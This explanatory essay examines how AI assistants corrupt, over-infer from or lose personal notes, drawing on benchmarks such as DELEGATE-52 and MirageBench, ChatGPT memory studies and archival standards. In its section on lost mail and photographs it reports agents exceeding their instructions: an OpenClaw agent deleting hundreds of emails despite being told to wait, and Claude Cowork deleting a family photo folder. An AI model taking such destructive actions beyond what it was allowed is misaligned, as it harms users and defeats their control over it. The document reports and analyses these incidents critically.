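A reconstruction score measures what survives, not the quality of the edit. An edit that a model only half completed might be easier to reverse. In a sample of 12,409 steps, a judging model found that models had carried out about one in six only partially, so the scores may be slightly too high. The score also doesn't distinguish errors made in the edit from errors made in its reversal. The method excludes edits that nobody can reverse precisely, such as shortening a diary or improving its style.

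In May 2026, after the paper had attracted attention, the same researchers published a follow-up, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools, but gives no figures for how much these measures help. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, and at under 1% for Python.

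Ordinary use is easier than the benchmark in some ways and harder in others. Few people would ask an assistant to take apart and reassemble the same ledger ten times, and many everyday edits touch only a line or two. But a few years of notes would be far longer than the test documents, and real requests are often vaguer than the benchmark's instructions.

The percentages are also out of date for current assistants. The newest model in the April 2026 paper, GPT 5.4, came out in March 2026. Among OpenAI's models, the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4 in 16 months. Later models probably preserve more, but it is hard to guess how much more from that trend, particularly for large, rare failures. GPT-5.5's oversized repairs suggest that a newer model can still change more than its task requires.

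### Lost mail and lost photographs

Deletion is easier to notice than a changed digit, and some owners have described it in public. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an OpenClaw agent work through her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 messages, though Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it deleted the entire inbox. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

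The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. This is her own diagnosis, but it fits the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which agents deleted email without permission only after compaction. A test on a small inbox couldn't have exposed the problem if the inbox never filled the model's context window. Whatever the cause, her instruction was only text in the agent's prompt. If the software had blocked deletions until she approved them, the agent couldn't have deleted email without her approval, even after losing the instruction.

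Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had a worse scare with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with files on a person's computer. He asked it to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account, as summarized in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were more than 15,000 photos, including wedding pictures. The agent had used terminal commands, which delete files without moving them to the Trash, and the usual recovery tools failed.

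The photos survived because copies had been in iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to a feature that restores files deleted within the last 30 days, dev.ua reported. The recovery worked only because Apple had kept the copies after the deletion and Davidov noticed in time. Users can't restore files that have been permanently removed from iCloud, according to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*.

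Maya would be less likely to recover the 250. Her ledger would still be in its folder, so it wouldn't appear in a list of deleted files, and she might not look at the amount until Tom next mentioned the loan. Version history, which keeps earlier copies of a file, could restore the original figure if it went back far enough and the assistant couldn't erase it.

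## Conclusions about a person that the notes do not support

An assistant can leave all of Maya's notes untouched and still store a claim she never made. From the two notes about Tom's loan, it might conclude that Tom is unreliable or that Maya has money problems. Over-inference is asserting something about a person that the evidence does not support. It differs from certainty inflation, which strengthens a claim the person did make.

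Unsupported conclusions about a person are harder to check than wrong numbers. A reader who checks "Tom paid 350" against the notes will find 250 and recognize the mistake, but the notes contain nothing on the subject that could contradict "Maya has money problems."

### From restatement to fabrication

Maya's notes about Tom read "Lent Tom £400. He says June." and "Tom paid 250." They support some of the conclusions an assistant could draw much better than others.

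| Grade | Possible entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "Maya lent Tom £400 on 14 May" | The wording and date of the note |
| Calculation | "Tom still owes £150" | 400 − 250, if the notes are complete |
| Common-sense inference | "Tom said he would repay the loan in June" | The usual meaning of "He says June" after a loan |
| Stereotype | "Maya has money problems" | An idea about the kind of people who write down debts |
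| Fabrication | "Tom is Maya's brother" | Nothing |

The calculation is less secure than it looks, even if the 250 was in pounds and went towards the loan. If Tom also made a payment x that Maya didn't write down, the debt is

400 − 250 − x = 150 − x.

So £150 is outstanding only if x = 0, which the notes can't establish. Tom may have paid the rest in cash. A safer entry would be "£150 outstanding on 2 July, going by Maya's notes." *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper, reports a similar mistake by the company's own assistant. The model "often assumes that a transaction record equals a completed action," so it might recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it.

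The notes partly support the conclusion "Tom is unreliable." Tom mentioned June, and his only recorded payment came on 2 July and didn't cover the loan. But a single late payment can't establish a lasting trait like unreliability, and Maya may have agreed to the delay. Models also seem biased towards strong judgments of character. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire from conversations. They chose the neutral option less often than people did and leaned towards the extremes.

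A common error is to infer a lasting trait from a single event. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had three people check 1,983 attributes that Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, had extracted from the chats of 47 real and 30 simulated users. The annotators flagged 1,225 as uncertain or wrong, though they often disagreed with one another. In 54% of the flagged cases the model had overgeneralized, for example by inferring that someone "is learning French" from one request for a translation. In another 16% it had treated the content of a task as fact about the user, for example by attributing five years of marketing experience to someone who had asked for a fictional cover letter.

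### How MirageBench counts unsupported claims

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a benchmark for over-inference. It has 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as occupation, hobbies and living situation. The model sees only three facts, in the person's own words. One of these people works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee.

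The model then answers six requests. It writes a dating profile, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, drafts a letter of recommendation, picks a birthday gift for $100, describes the user's home, and guesses what stresses the user most. Twelve models did this for all 150 personas. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and graded each one as grounded, reasonable, stereotype or fabricated. A reasonable claim goes one common-sense step beyond the facts. The over-inference rate of a model is

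OI = (N_stereotype + N_fabricated) / N_total.

If an assistant made the five claims about Maya and Tom in the table above, two would count as over-inference, a rate of 40%. The calculation among them would presumably count as reasonable, since MirageBench has no separate grade for calculations.

The grade depends only on the three facts. If a model guesses that the software engineer likes science fiction and the hidden profile confirms it, the claim still counts as unsupported. So MirageBench measures faithfulness, and its results don't show how many of the claims were false.

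Every model over-inferred in more than a third of its claims. Rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The average was 41.6%, made up of 31.1% fabrication and 10.5% stereotype. Newer and larger models did somewhat better: GPT-5.5's rate was 38.5%, compared with 45.1% for GPT-4o mini.

To check the grading, one person labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's decisions. The person and the judge agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time. The person was stricter in 14 of the 20 disagreements, so the judge doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem, as the benchmark defines it.

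The personas form three equal groups: stereotypical ones that fit common expectations, such as a female nurse who likes yoga; counter-stereotypical ones that defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds; and neutral ones. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the stereotypical group, 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical group and 43.9% for the neutral group. All twelve models had a higher rate for the stereotypical group than for the counter-stereotypical group, by 4.0 to 10.5 points.

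Models drew unsupported conclusions less often about the unusual people, perhaps because a kindergarten teacher who lifts weights doesn't fit a stereotype that a model could use to fill in details. But these people may be no safer from false entries, because a cliché about kindergarten teachers is unsupported for any teacher but more likely to be wrong about one who lifts weights.

### How much the imaginative requests matter

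A request to describe someone's home almost forces the model to invent. The rates for the six requests differ widely, in percent:

| Request | Number of claims | Grounded | Over-inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 31,238 | 15.0 | 57.8 |
| Letter of recommendation | 26,885 | 12.0 | 48.2 |
| Main source of stress | 20,085 | 22.0 | 39.8 |
| Weekend itinerary | 25,971 | 26.0 | 38.7 |
| Dating profile | 20,052 | 34.0 | 28.5 |
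| Birthday gift | 19,385 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the top of this range as 59%. The first request, "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", asks for a guess, but MirageBench does not account for that. It also does not account for caution, since one of the paper's examples of a stereotype is an answer that the engineer's apartment "probably has a modern, functional design."

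The two imaginative requests, the home and the letter, produced 40% of all claims and slightly more than half of the over-inferred ones. Overall, 41.8% of claims were over-inferred. Excluding the home lowers that rate to about 37%, and excluding the letter as well lowers it to about 34%. The imaginative requests therefore raise the overall rate noticeably, but over-inference was still common without them.

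Some of the remaining 34% is also debatable. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that the user was planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated because none of the three facts mentioned travel. The gift request is probably the fairest test, since a model can answer it from the stated hobbies, for example by suggesting a chalk bag for a climber. Even there, the rate ranged from 21.8% to 34.2% across models.

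None of the six requests involves storing anything, so these figures are not memory error rates. A model that invents "exceptional leadership" for a letter of recommendation is following the conventions of such letters. The invention becomes a problem for the user's records if a memory system later extracts it as a fact, as the systems in HaluMem did with some of the assistant's false remarks.

The models did much better when Sun and colleagues simply asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts and give a reason for each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a more lenient standard than "unsupported", so the contrast with 42% could be overstated. Still, the result suggests that developers should ask for inferences in a separate step rather than extract them from letters and dating profiles.

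### Whether a model can audit itself

A memory system could ask the model to review its own claims before storing them. In MirageBench, each model graded the claims in its own answers, on the same scale as the judge. These are the over-inference rates for five of the twelve, in percent:

| Model | By its own audit | By the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1 | 45.1 |
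| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4 | 38.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2 | 43.1 |

Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Models that reported the least over-inference tended to commit the most. The researchers attribute this to some models grading leniently and rating nearly everything as reasonable, and say that models with stricter standards may also write more cautiously.

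With only twelve models, several from the same companies, the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The result also depends heavily on two weak models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.33. The data are enough to conclude that a low self-reported rate is no evidence that a model is careful, but too uncertain to conclude that it is evidence of carelessness.

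Self-audits were more useful for comparing answers by the same model. Sun and colleagues tested how well an audit separated a model's worse answers from its better ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus. A developer could therefore use audits to decide which answers to check first.

Another option is to have a separate model check the attributes. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to do this, using judgments from the annotators who had flagged the French lessons. It caught 93% of the problematic attributes, though about four in ten of its alarms were false. In a trial with 250 attributes, the checker sent doubtful ones back to the extracting model for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. False alarms do little harm here because the extracting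 model can keep a supported attribute or soften its wording.

### Inferences that pile up

Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot on storage. They gave each model three facts about a persona, followed by eight rounds of new messages, and had it update a structured profile after each round. GPT-5.5 averaged 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5. GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15, but only because it replaced most of its entries every time.

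The pilot covered just two personas, and its instructions encouraged profiles to grow by telling the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The lack of corrections is more telling, since the instructions allowed corrections. GPT-5.5 dropped only 0.4% of its entries per round, and the researchers found no case in which any model withdrew an inference because of a later message. In one profile, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun", which should have cast doubt on the entry even though it didn't flatly contradict it.

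Inferences may be especially likely to persist because people rarely say anything that addresses them. Maya could correct the size of the loan by mentioning the right amount, but she would be unlikely to mention that she has no money problems unless she knew an assistant had recorded that she did.

### What ChatGPT stored about real users

The evidence so far comes largely from invented people or from software that researchers set up themselves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually saved, using ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had requested under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated to research. The donations came from a larger collection of 300 users, which *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes as running from July 2025 to January 2026.

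The histories contain traces of the tool ChatGPT used to save memories. Dash and colleagues searched for these traces and linked each saved memory to the user message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

Users had asked for only 84 of the memories, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by looking for expressions such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". The examples they list are all English, while most of the participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have had to miss a great many to change the finding that most memories were unrequested.

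About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, which includes ordinary details such as names. Only 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, mostly about health, but 35 of the 65 people had at least one such memory. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labeling and agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time.

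By a separate count, 52% of the memories described something psychological. Most of these recorded a wish or a goal, but one stated that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions." The entry alone doesn't show whether the user said so or ChatGPT inferred it.

The paper's main figure for faithfulness is that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, and a memory can reuse those words but change their meaning. "Tom paid £400" consists entirely of words from Maya's two notes about the loan, but it is wrong. The history also included earlier memories written by ChatGPT, so one unsupported memory could make the next appear grounded. When the comparison covered only the user's own messages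 in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups amount to nearly three memories per person. Some of these may have been accurate, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. But this test also accepted ChatGPT's earlier memories as evidence, so it may have missed other unsupported memories.

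Studies also differ on which inferences are fair. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated that as weakly supported, but many people would call it a reasonable guess. MirageBench gives "might be a night owl" as an example of a reasonable claim about someone who had watched anime until 4 a.m., though it infers a habit from one night.

Even so, 9% is far below MirageBench's 42%. The saved memories usually came from something the user had just written, and ChatGPT did not have a letter or dating profile to fill with details. But the 9% may not apply to ChatGPT's newer memory, because the study covers the older list of memories. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the newer version as a prose profile divided into categories such as work and travel. A connected account of someone's life leaves more gaps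 to fill than separate facts do.

### Why people may still want inferences

An assistant that only repeated Maya's notes would be of limited use to her. She might be glad of a reminder in August that Tom doesn't seem to have paid everything back, and the assistant would need a calculation and an assumption to produce it. In an example from Google, an employee asked about tires for the family van, and Gemini found photos of road trips to Oklahoma and suggested an all-weather option as well as one for daily driving. Researchers also treat such inference as desirable. *P-ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes inferring a person's broader patterns among its five types of task.

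The strongest evidence that inference can be useful comes from a system that labels its guesses. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that monitors what a person does on a computer and writes statements about them. Each statement has a confidence score and links to the observations behind it. After a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the software marks it as certain that the user has been invited, but assigns a confidence of only 0.4 to the statement that the user needs a suit.

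Eighteen people judged statements the software had derived from their email. They rated 76% of them accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence scores. Five other people let an assistant based on the system watch their screens for five days, and two of them asked to keep it afterwards. The groups were small, but the confidence scores helped separate good guesses from bad ones.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, adapted this design to ChatGPT histories and showed 18 regular users what a model could infer about them. The participants rated 77% of 215 inferences as accurate and reacted with more curiosity than distress. One compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some objected to accurate inferences that they thought an assistant had no need to know, and others objected to errors.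 One participant wanted to reply "chat, you're wrong" to a profile that described a single request as a habit.

These ratings don't contradict MirageBench, because the participants judged truth, not faithfulness. The 77% also isn't a general accuracy rate, because participants chose half of what they rated and the software chose the other half for its sensitivity.

Inferences don't always improve answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, annotators judged 55% of personalized answers no better than generic ones, even though the models had received only attributes that people considered relevant. The annotators were not the users, who might have appreciated the personalization more.

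Figures from Sun and colleagues suggest that a model could stop over-inferring and still personalize its answers, although they argue that "eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalization." On average, 26% of the claims were grounded and another 32% were reasonable, so a model that dropped every stereotype and fabrication would still have kept more than half of its claims. Sun and colleagues also recommend marking each stored statement as stated, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without evidence, and treating inferences without evidence as hypotheses.

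The wording of a guess matters as much as its label, since Kwon's experiments showed that some models ignore a warning attached to a confident sentence. For Maya, the assistant could write, "Tom may still owe you £150. You noted a £400 loan on 14 May and a payment of 250 on 2 July. Has he paid anything else?" She can check that against two notes and answer in a word. The assistant doesn't need an opinion of Tom's character to write this reminder.

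## What archivists require of a trustworthy record

Maya can check the reminder about Tom against her two notes only if both still exist, nobody has changed them, and she can tell her own words from the assistant's. Archivists face the same problem, but their readers often arrive long after the writer has died, when nobody can say what a note meant or whether someone altered it. So since the 19th century, archivists have developed rules about what to keep with a record and what never to do to it.

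### Provenance and original order

Archives group records by who made them, rather than by subject as a library does with books, because a memo or receipt often makes sense only alongside other papers from the same office or person. Archivists call this the principle of provenance. A record's provenance is where it came from, who made it and in what context, including its ties to other records by the same maker. All of one maker's records form a fonds.

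The principle forbids archivists to mix the records of different makers or to change the order in which a maker kept them, known as original order. The rule against mixing dates from 1841, when the French interior ministry told local archives to group records by the body that had produced them. Archivists could still sort each group by subject. The Prussian state archives ended that in 1881 by requiring archivists to keep the originating office's order, and an influential Dutch manual of 1898 set out both rules. Sorting by subject had split up papers that explained one another, much as sorting by topic could separate the record of Maya's suspected penicillin allergy from the test result.

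Software developers often use "provenance" more narrowly, for the lineage of a single item. *Memory-R2*, for example, gives each stored fact an identifier that leads back to one turn of a conversation. An archivist would also want to know how that turn relates to others. *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002), from InterPARES, an international research project on digital records, uses the term "archival bond" for the link between a record and the others that belong to the same activity. The researchers found that many working systems did not capture this link at all. The link matters a good deal for Maya, because if an entry points only to "Allergy test negative", its source is correct but a reader still can't tell which allergy the clinic tested for.

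It isn't always obvious who made a record. The Canadian archival scholar Tom Nesmith examined a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Nesmith argued that its provenance includes Steinbruck, the Indigenous practice of writing on birchbark, the family that preserved the journal and the editors who published it. A chat with an assistant has at least two makers. In the experiment by Bensal and colleagues, Mem0 mixed two makers' records when it stored the assistant's advice about breakups as the user's own belief.

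### A genuine record can be wrong

Luciana Duranti, who directed InterPARES, divides the trustworthiness of a record into reliability, accuracy and authenticity. Duranti (2008) adds that archivists must be able to presume all three until someone proves otherwise.

Reliability is how far a record can be trusted as a statement of fact. It depends on the author's competence, the record's completeness and the controls on its creation, according to a definition that InterPARES Trust, a later stage of the project, takes from Duranti and Corinne Rogers. Accuracy is whether the content is correct. A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has falsified it. The archival scholar Heather MacNeil uses only two qualities, reliability and authenticity, and includes accurate statement of the facts in reliability.

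Suppose the clinic told Maya that her result was unclear, and in a hurry she wrote "Allergy test negative." The note is wrong about the test, but it is still an authentic record because Maya wrote it on 20 February and nobody has changed it since. It is also good evidence of what she believed that day. As Gilliland-Swetland (2002) points out, archival authenticity doesn't guarantee that records were accurate or complete when they came from their creator.

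An assistant that finds the clinic's letter might try to help by correcting Maya's note. Her file would then be more accurate, but it would contain a sentence dated 20 February that she didn't write on that day. An archivist would leave the note alone and put the letter beside it. Conversely, if an assistant added "Tom paid me £250 today" to her notes under 2 July as though Maya had written it, the note would be a forgery even if every word were true.

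Authenticity is therefore different from faithfulness, though an assistant needs both. For example, a summary can be faithful to a ledger that an assistant has altered.

Reliability is harder to establish for private notes, but archivists' criteria still help to rank them. ISO 15489-1, the records management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016), recommends that people with direct knowledge of an event record it at the time or soon afterwards. Maya's note of Tom's payment appears to meet this criterion, since she received the payment herself and apparently noted it the same day. Her first note is weaker because it passes on Dr Osei's opinion about a rash that may have been weeks old. Derived entries need another test. Duranti and Rogers describe a view from digital forensics that the trustworthiness of a computer-generated document depends on the software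 that made it. On that view, the memory systems' low accuracy in the HaluMem tests means that their entries deserve little trust until someone has compared them with the originals.

### Identity and integrity

To show that a record is authentic, an archivist has to establish its identity and its integrity. *Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* frames these as the questions of whether the supposed writer really wrote the record and whether anyone has since altered its essential character. InterPARES lists the facts that should stay attached to every record so that a later reader can answer both. The right-hand column applies the list to Maya's fifth note, "Tom paid 250."

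| What InterPARES asks for | Maya's fifth note |
|---|---|
| **Identity** | |
| Author, in whose name the record exists | Maya |
| Writer, who chose the words, if different | Also Maya |
| Originator, whose account produced or sent it, if different | Also Maya |
| Addressee | Maya herself |
| Action or matter | Repayment of Tom's loan |
| Dates written, received, filed and sent | Written 2 July; sent to the assistant 5 August |
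| Archival bond | Follows the note of 14 May about the £400 |
| Attachments | None |
| **Integrity** | |
| Office handling the matter | None; Maya does it herself |
| Office responsible for the official copy | None; the copy on her phone serves |
| Types of annotation added later | None |
| Technical changes | Any conversion when the note left the phone |

Some of this looks pedantic for a three-word note, and the two rows about offices barely apply, but the distinction between author and writer suits assistants rather well. If Maya asks for an email to Tom and approves the draft, she is its author, but a model chose the words. InterPARES reserves both roles for people and organizations, so the model doesn't properly fit either. Still, a field that distinguished author from writer would keep someone from later treating the model's wording as evidence of Maya's feelings.

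The list has four kinds of date, but none is the date of the event. In an office that records its business as it happens, the event and the record are usually close in time. For private notes like Maya's, an assistant would have to add a field for the event's date.

InterPARES considers a record intact if the message it was meant to communicate is unaltered, even if some bits of the file have changed. An authentic copy of an email may contain only the text, author, recipients and date, while a copy of a map has to keep its colors and other visual features. By this test, changing the font of Maya's first note is harmless, but dropping the question mark from "Rash after penicillin?" is not. The test depends on judging which features carry the message, and a general-purpose assistant will sometimes judge wrongly. Keeping the exact characters of a short text is easy and makes that judgment unnecessary.

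InterPARES recognizes three kinds of copy. A copy in the form of the original is identical to it, an imitative copy reproduces the content and form but remains distinguishable from the original, and a simple copy reproduces only the content. A summary replaces the content with new wording, which makes it a new document with its own maker and date. Even a good one can't stand in for the record as an authentic copy.

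Archivists also hold their own copying to a stricter standard than the creator's habits. The eight requirements for records still with their creator are cumulative, so each one that the creator meets strengthens the presumption of authenticity. The three for an archive's copies are all compulsory. They call for

- unbroken custody, also called a chain of custody, with security controls and unchanged content
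- documentation of each reproduction, including its date, the person responsible and any known failure to reproduce the record fully
- a description of the whole fonds that reports what changes the records have undergone.

This division could work for assistants too. Nobody can expect Maya to date every note and name every currency, but software that copies her notes should keep everything she did write.

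A break in custody can be hard to repair. If a user imports a summary from another assistant and then closes the old account, nobody can trace a mistaken claim in the summary to its source. InterPARES suggests several ways to verify a doubtful record, such as comparing it with copies kept elsewhere, checking the audit trail (a log of every change) and getting testimony from a trusted third party.

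These requirements apply only to records. InterPARES requires a record to have a fixed form, stable content, an archival bond and an identifiable context. A profile that a background process keeps rewriting, like ChatGPT's newer memory, doesn't have stable content. It could become a series of records if the software saved each dated version, and Maya could then find out what the assistant had stored about her in April.

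### ISO 15489 and visible changes

ISO 15489 covers records in everyday business use, while InterPARES started from the needs of archives. ISO 15489 lists four characteristics a record should have. An authentic record is provably what it purports to be, and the stated agent created or sent it at the stated time. A reliable record gives a full and accurate account of the facts and is safe to depend on in later work. A record with integrity is complete and unaltered. A useable record can be found, presented and interpreted within a reasonable time.

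ISO allows an "unaltered" record to have annotations, additions and even deletions, as long as the organization authorizes them and each one is explicitly indicated and traceable. This rule suits personal files better than a ban on changes would. An assistant could add "probably pounds" beside Maya's 250 if the note carried its own date and the assistant's name. Inserting a pound sign into her sentence would remove the evidence that she had left it out.

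Useability is a separate requirement because an assistant could meet the other three by storing every note untouched in a folder that nobody can search. ISO also calls for records of related transactions to stay linked, so a useable record of Tom's payment links to the record of the loan.

The standard distinguishes metadata that is fixed when a record enters the system from metadata that builds up as people and software use the record. Maya's name and the date of her note are fixed at entry, while the dates on which an assistant read, moved or summarized the note are added later. The standard also counts software as an "agent" if it routinely carries out records processes. An assistant that files Maya's notes every night would qualify, so its name should appear in the history of each note it handles.

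### Paradata

A history of that kind can show that an assistant summarized a note on 5 August without showing how. Archivists have borrowed the term "paradata" for documentation of the tools, procedures and people that processed a record. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) proposes paradata as a framework for documenting the use of AI in archives.

They trace the word to the survey researcher Mick Couper, who in the late 1990s saw the value of the keystrokes and cursor movements that survey software could collect along with people's answers. Specialists in digital heritage then adopted it. Someone who builds a computer model of a ruined temple has to invent the missing parts. Under the London Charter, a set of principles for such work, the makers should document their reasoning and say whether a reconstruction is based on evidence or hypothetical. An assistant that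 writes a connected account of Maya's year from a few notes has a similar task.

Mark Mudge, who also works on digital heritage, preferred the term "provenance" to "paradata". He called the boundary between paradata and metadata a "distinction without a difference", though he agreed that makers should document their process. Under either term, the useful facts about an assistant's entry "Maya plans to leave her job" would be the model and its version, the instructions it received, the notes it read, the date, and whether Maya had approved the result.

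Such a log lists the model's inputs but can't explain why it turned "leaning towards" into "plans". Cameron and colleagues note that AI tools are often inscrutable even to their designers. Still, the logged instructions can make an error easier to suspect. A reader who knew that the extraction prompt had asked for "distinct, atomic facts" would have reason to wonder whether Maya's original wording was more tentative.

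### The norms applied to an assistant

Archivists have partly extended their requirements from institutions to private individuals. InterPARES published guidelines for individuals who create digital records, such as artists, scientists and other professionals. The Welsh archives body Archifau Cymru's *Guidance document* (2026) still recommends them to people who create or collect digital material, but warns against relying on generic guidelines alone. Archivists have also begun to apply their rules to AI, as in the work on paradata. In March, ISO (2026) registered a project for a technical specification on records management in businesses that use AI, including the records that AI generates. A companion project by ISO (2026) covers the use of AI to manage records.

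Both ISO projects are for organizations, and the guidelines for individuals predate today's assistants. None of these documents covers what an assistant remembers about a private person. All the applications in the table therefore extend archivists' norms and are not rules that archivists have issued.

| Norm | What it would require of an assistant | Distortion it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate makers | Record who said each thing, and never store the assistant's words as the user's | A claim that loses its speaker |
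| Original order | Save the existing arrangement before regrouping notes, and show their dates | A suspicion cut off from the test that settled it |
| Archival bond | Link an entry to all the notes it depends on | A part payment that looks like full repayment |
| Reliability | Keep doubt and secondhand sources in the wording | Certainty inflation |
| Integrity | Change a source record only with the owner's authority, and mark the change | An altered amount in a ledger |
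| Unbroken custody | Keep originals available and log transfers between services | An imported claim that nobody can trace |
| Documented reproduction | State what a summary is known to omit | A silent omission |
| Paradata | Store the model, instructions and inputs behind each derived entry | An inference that looks like the user's own statement |

Engineers and AI researchers have reached some of the same requirements without starting from archival practice. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that consolidating a memory can strip the hedge from a finding and leave no record of how it was simplified. It argues that an agent that acts on a stored fact is in effect claiming that the fact still holds and was properly derived, so it should be possible to check both claims independently.

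However, the table has a large gap because none of its norms directly prevents over-inference. The entry "Tom is unreliable" could have the right dates, links to both notes about the loan and a complete log of the model's instructions, even though the notes don't support it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) states that "attaching a citation does not make the interpretation primary evidence." Good provenance makes such an entry easier to reject, but a person or another program still has to check it.

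The norms are also little help when a fact goes out of date without anyone saying so. Following them would preserve both Maya's March note about quitting and her September note about the new workplace, but wouldn't show that the second makes the first obsolete.

### Archives are selective too

Archivists have disputed the idea that archives hold a neutral record of the past. Verne Harris, who worked in South Africa's state archives, called what reaches a researcher "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver." Officials wrote down only part of what happened, much of what they wrote was lost or destroyed, and archivists kept only some of the rest. The Canadian archivist Terry Cook described how archivists had moved from seeing themselves as impartial guardians of evidence towards admitting that their choices help shape what a society remembers.

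This is a serious problem for anyone who promises users a complete and objective memory. Maya may not have written down every payment from Tom, and storing all six of her notes perfectly would not recover any payments she left out.

But the objection doesn't excuse careless processing. An archivist who rejects a box of receipts changes what survives, but doesn't alter the receipts that are kept. Archives can also document why they kept one series and destroyed another. An assistant has to select too, so the practical lesson from Harris and Cook is that it should record its selection. With even a short note, such as "Summarized 40 of your 212 notes, leaving out those on health", Maya would know where not to trust the result.

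### When the order is an accident

Prussian archives devised original order for offices where clerks filed papers according to a system, and it made most sense there. No clerk files Maya's notes, and her phone may list them by the date of the last edit, so correcting a typo would move an old note to the top. An assistant that treated this order as meaningful would only be preserving the phone's default setting.

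The archivist Catherine Hobbs argued in 2001 that rules designed for institutional records miss much of what makes personal papers valuable, including the character and inner life they reveal. Sue McKemmish had earlier defended a more traditional view, that diaries and letters can be evidence of a life and its relationships, much as business records are evidence of transactions. People differ greatly in how systematically they keep such papers.

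In 2010, Jennifer Meehan proposed treating original order in personal papers as a framework for working out how the records relate to one another, rather than as one correct sequence for the archivist to keep or restore. For Maya's notes, that would mean looking at dates, threads, folders and edits for signs of which notes belong together. The notes on either side of the undated peanut note could hint at its age, even if their order is accidental.

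Digital files also remove much of the old conflict between sorting records by subject and keeping their existing arrangement. A sheet of paper can lie in only one folder, so an archivist who sorts by subject destroys the previous arrangement. Software can keep that arrangement and also show the files by topic. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) found that archivists were already using AI to organize access by content, as a complement to provenance and original order.

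The extra view is useful because leaving thousands of notes in their original order would do little for Maya, even though it would satisfy a strict archivist. Mukk, Cremona and Setzer of Harvard's Library Innovation Lab wrote in August 2025 that people's digital collections have become "oddly inhospitable" to their owners. People can search for what they remember, but not for a screenshot they have forgotten saving.

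### Records that are still in use

The InterPARES requirements for copies concern inactive records, which their creator no longer needs for current work. Maya uses her notes every day. She can change the £400 to £450 if she got it wrong, rewrite a note that embarrasses her, or throw all her notes away. A system that treated them as a sealed historical collection would hinder her use of them.

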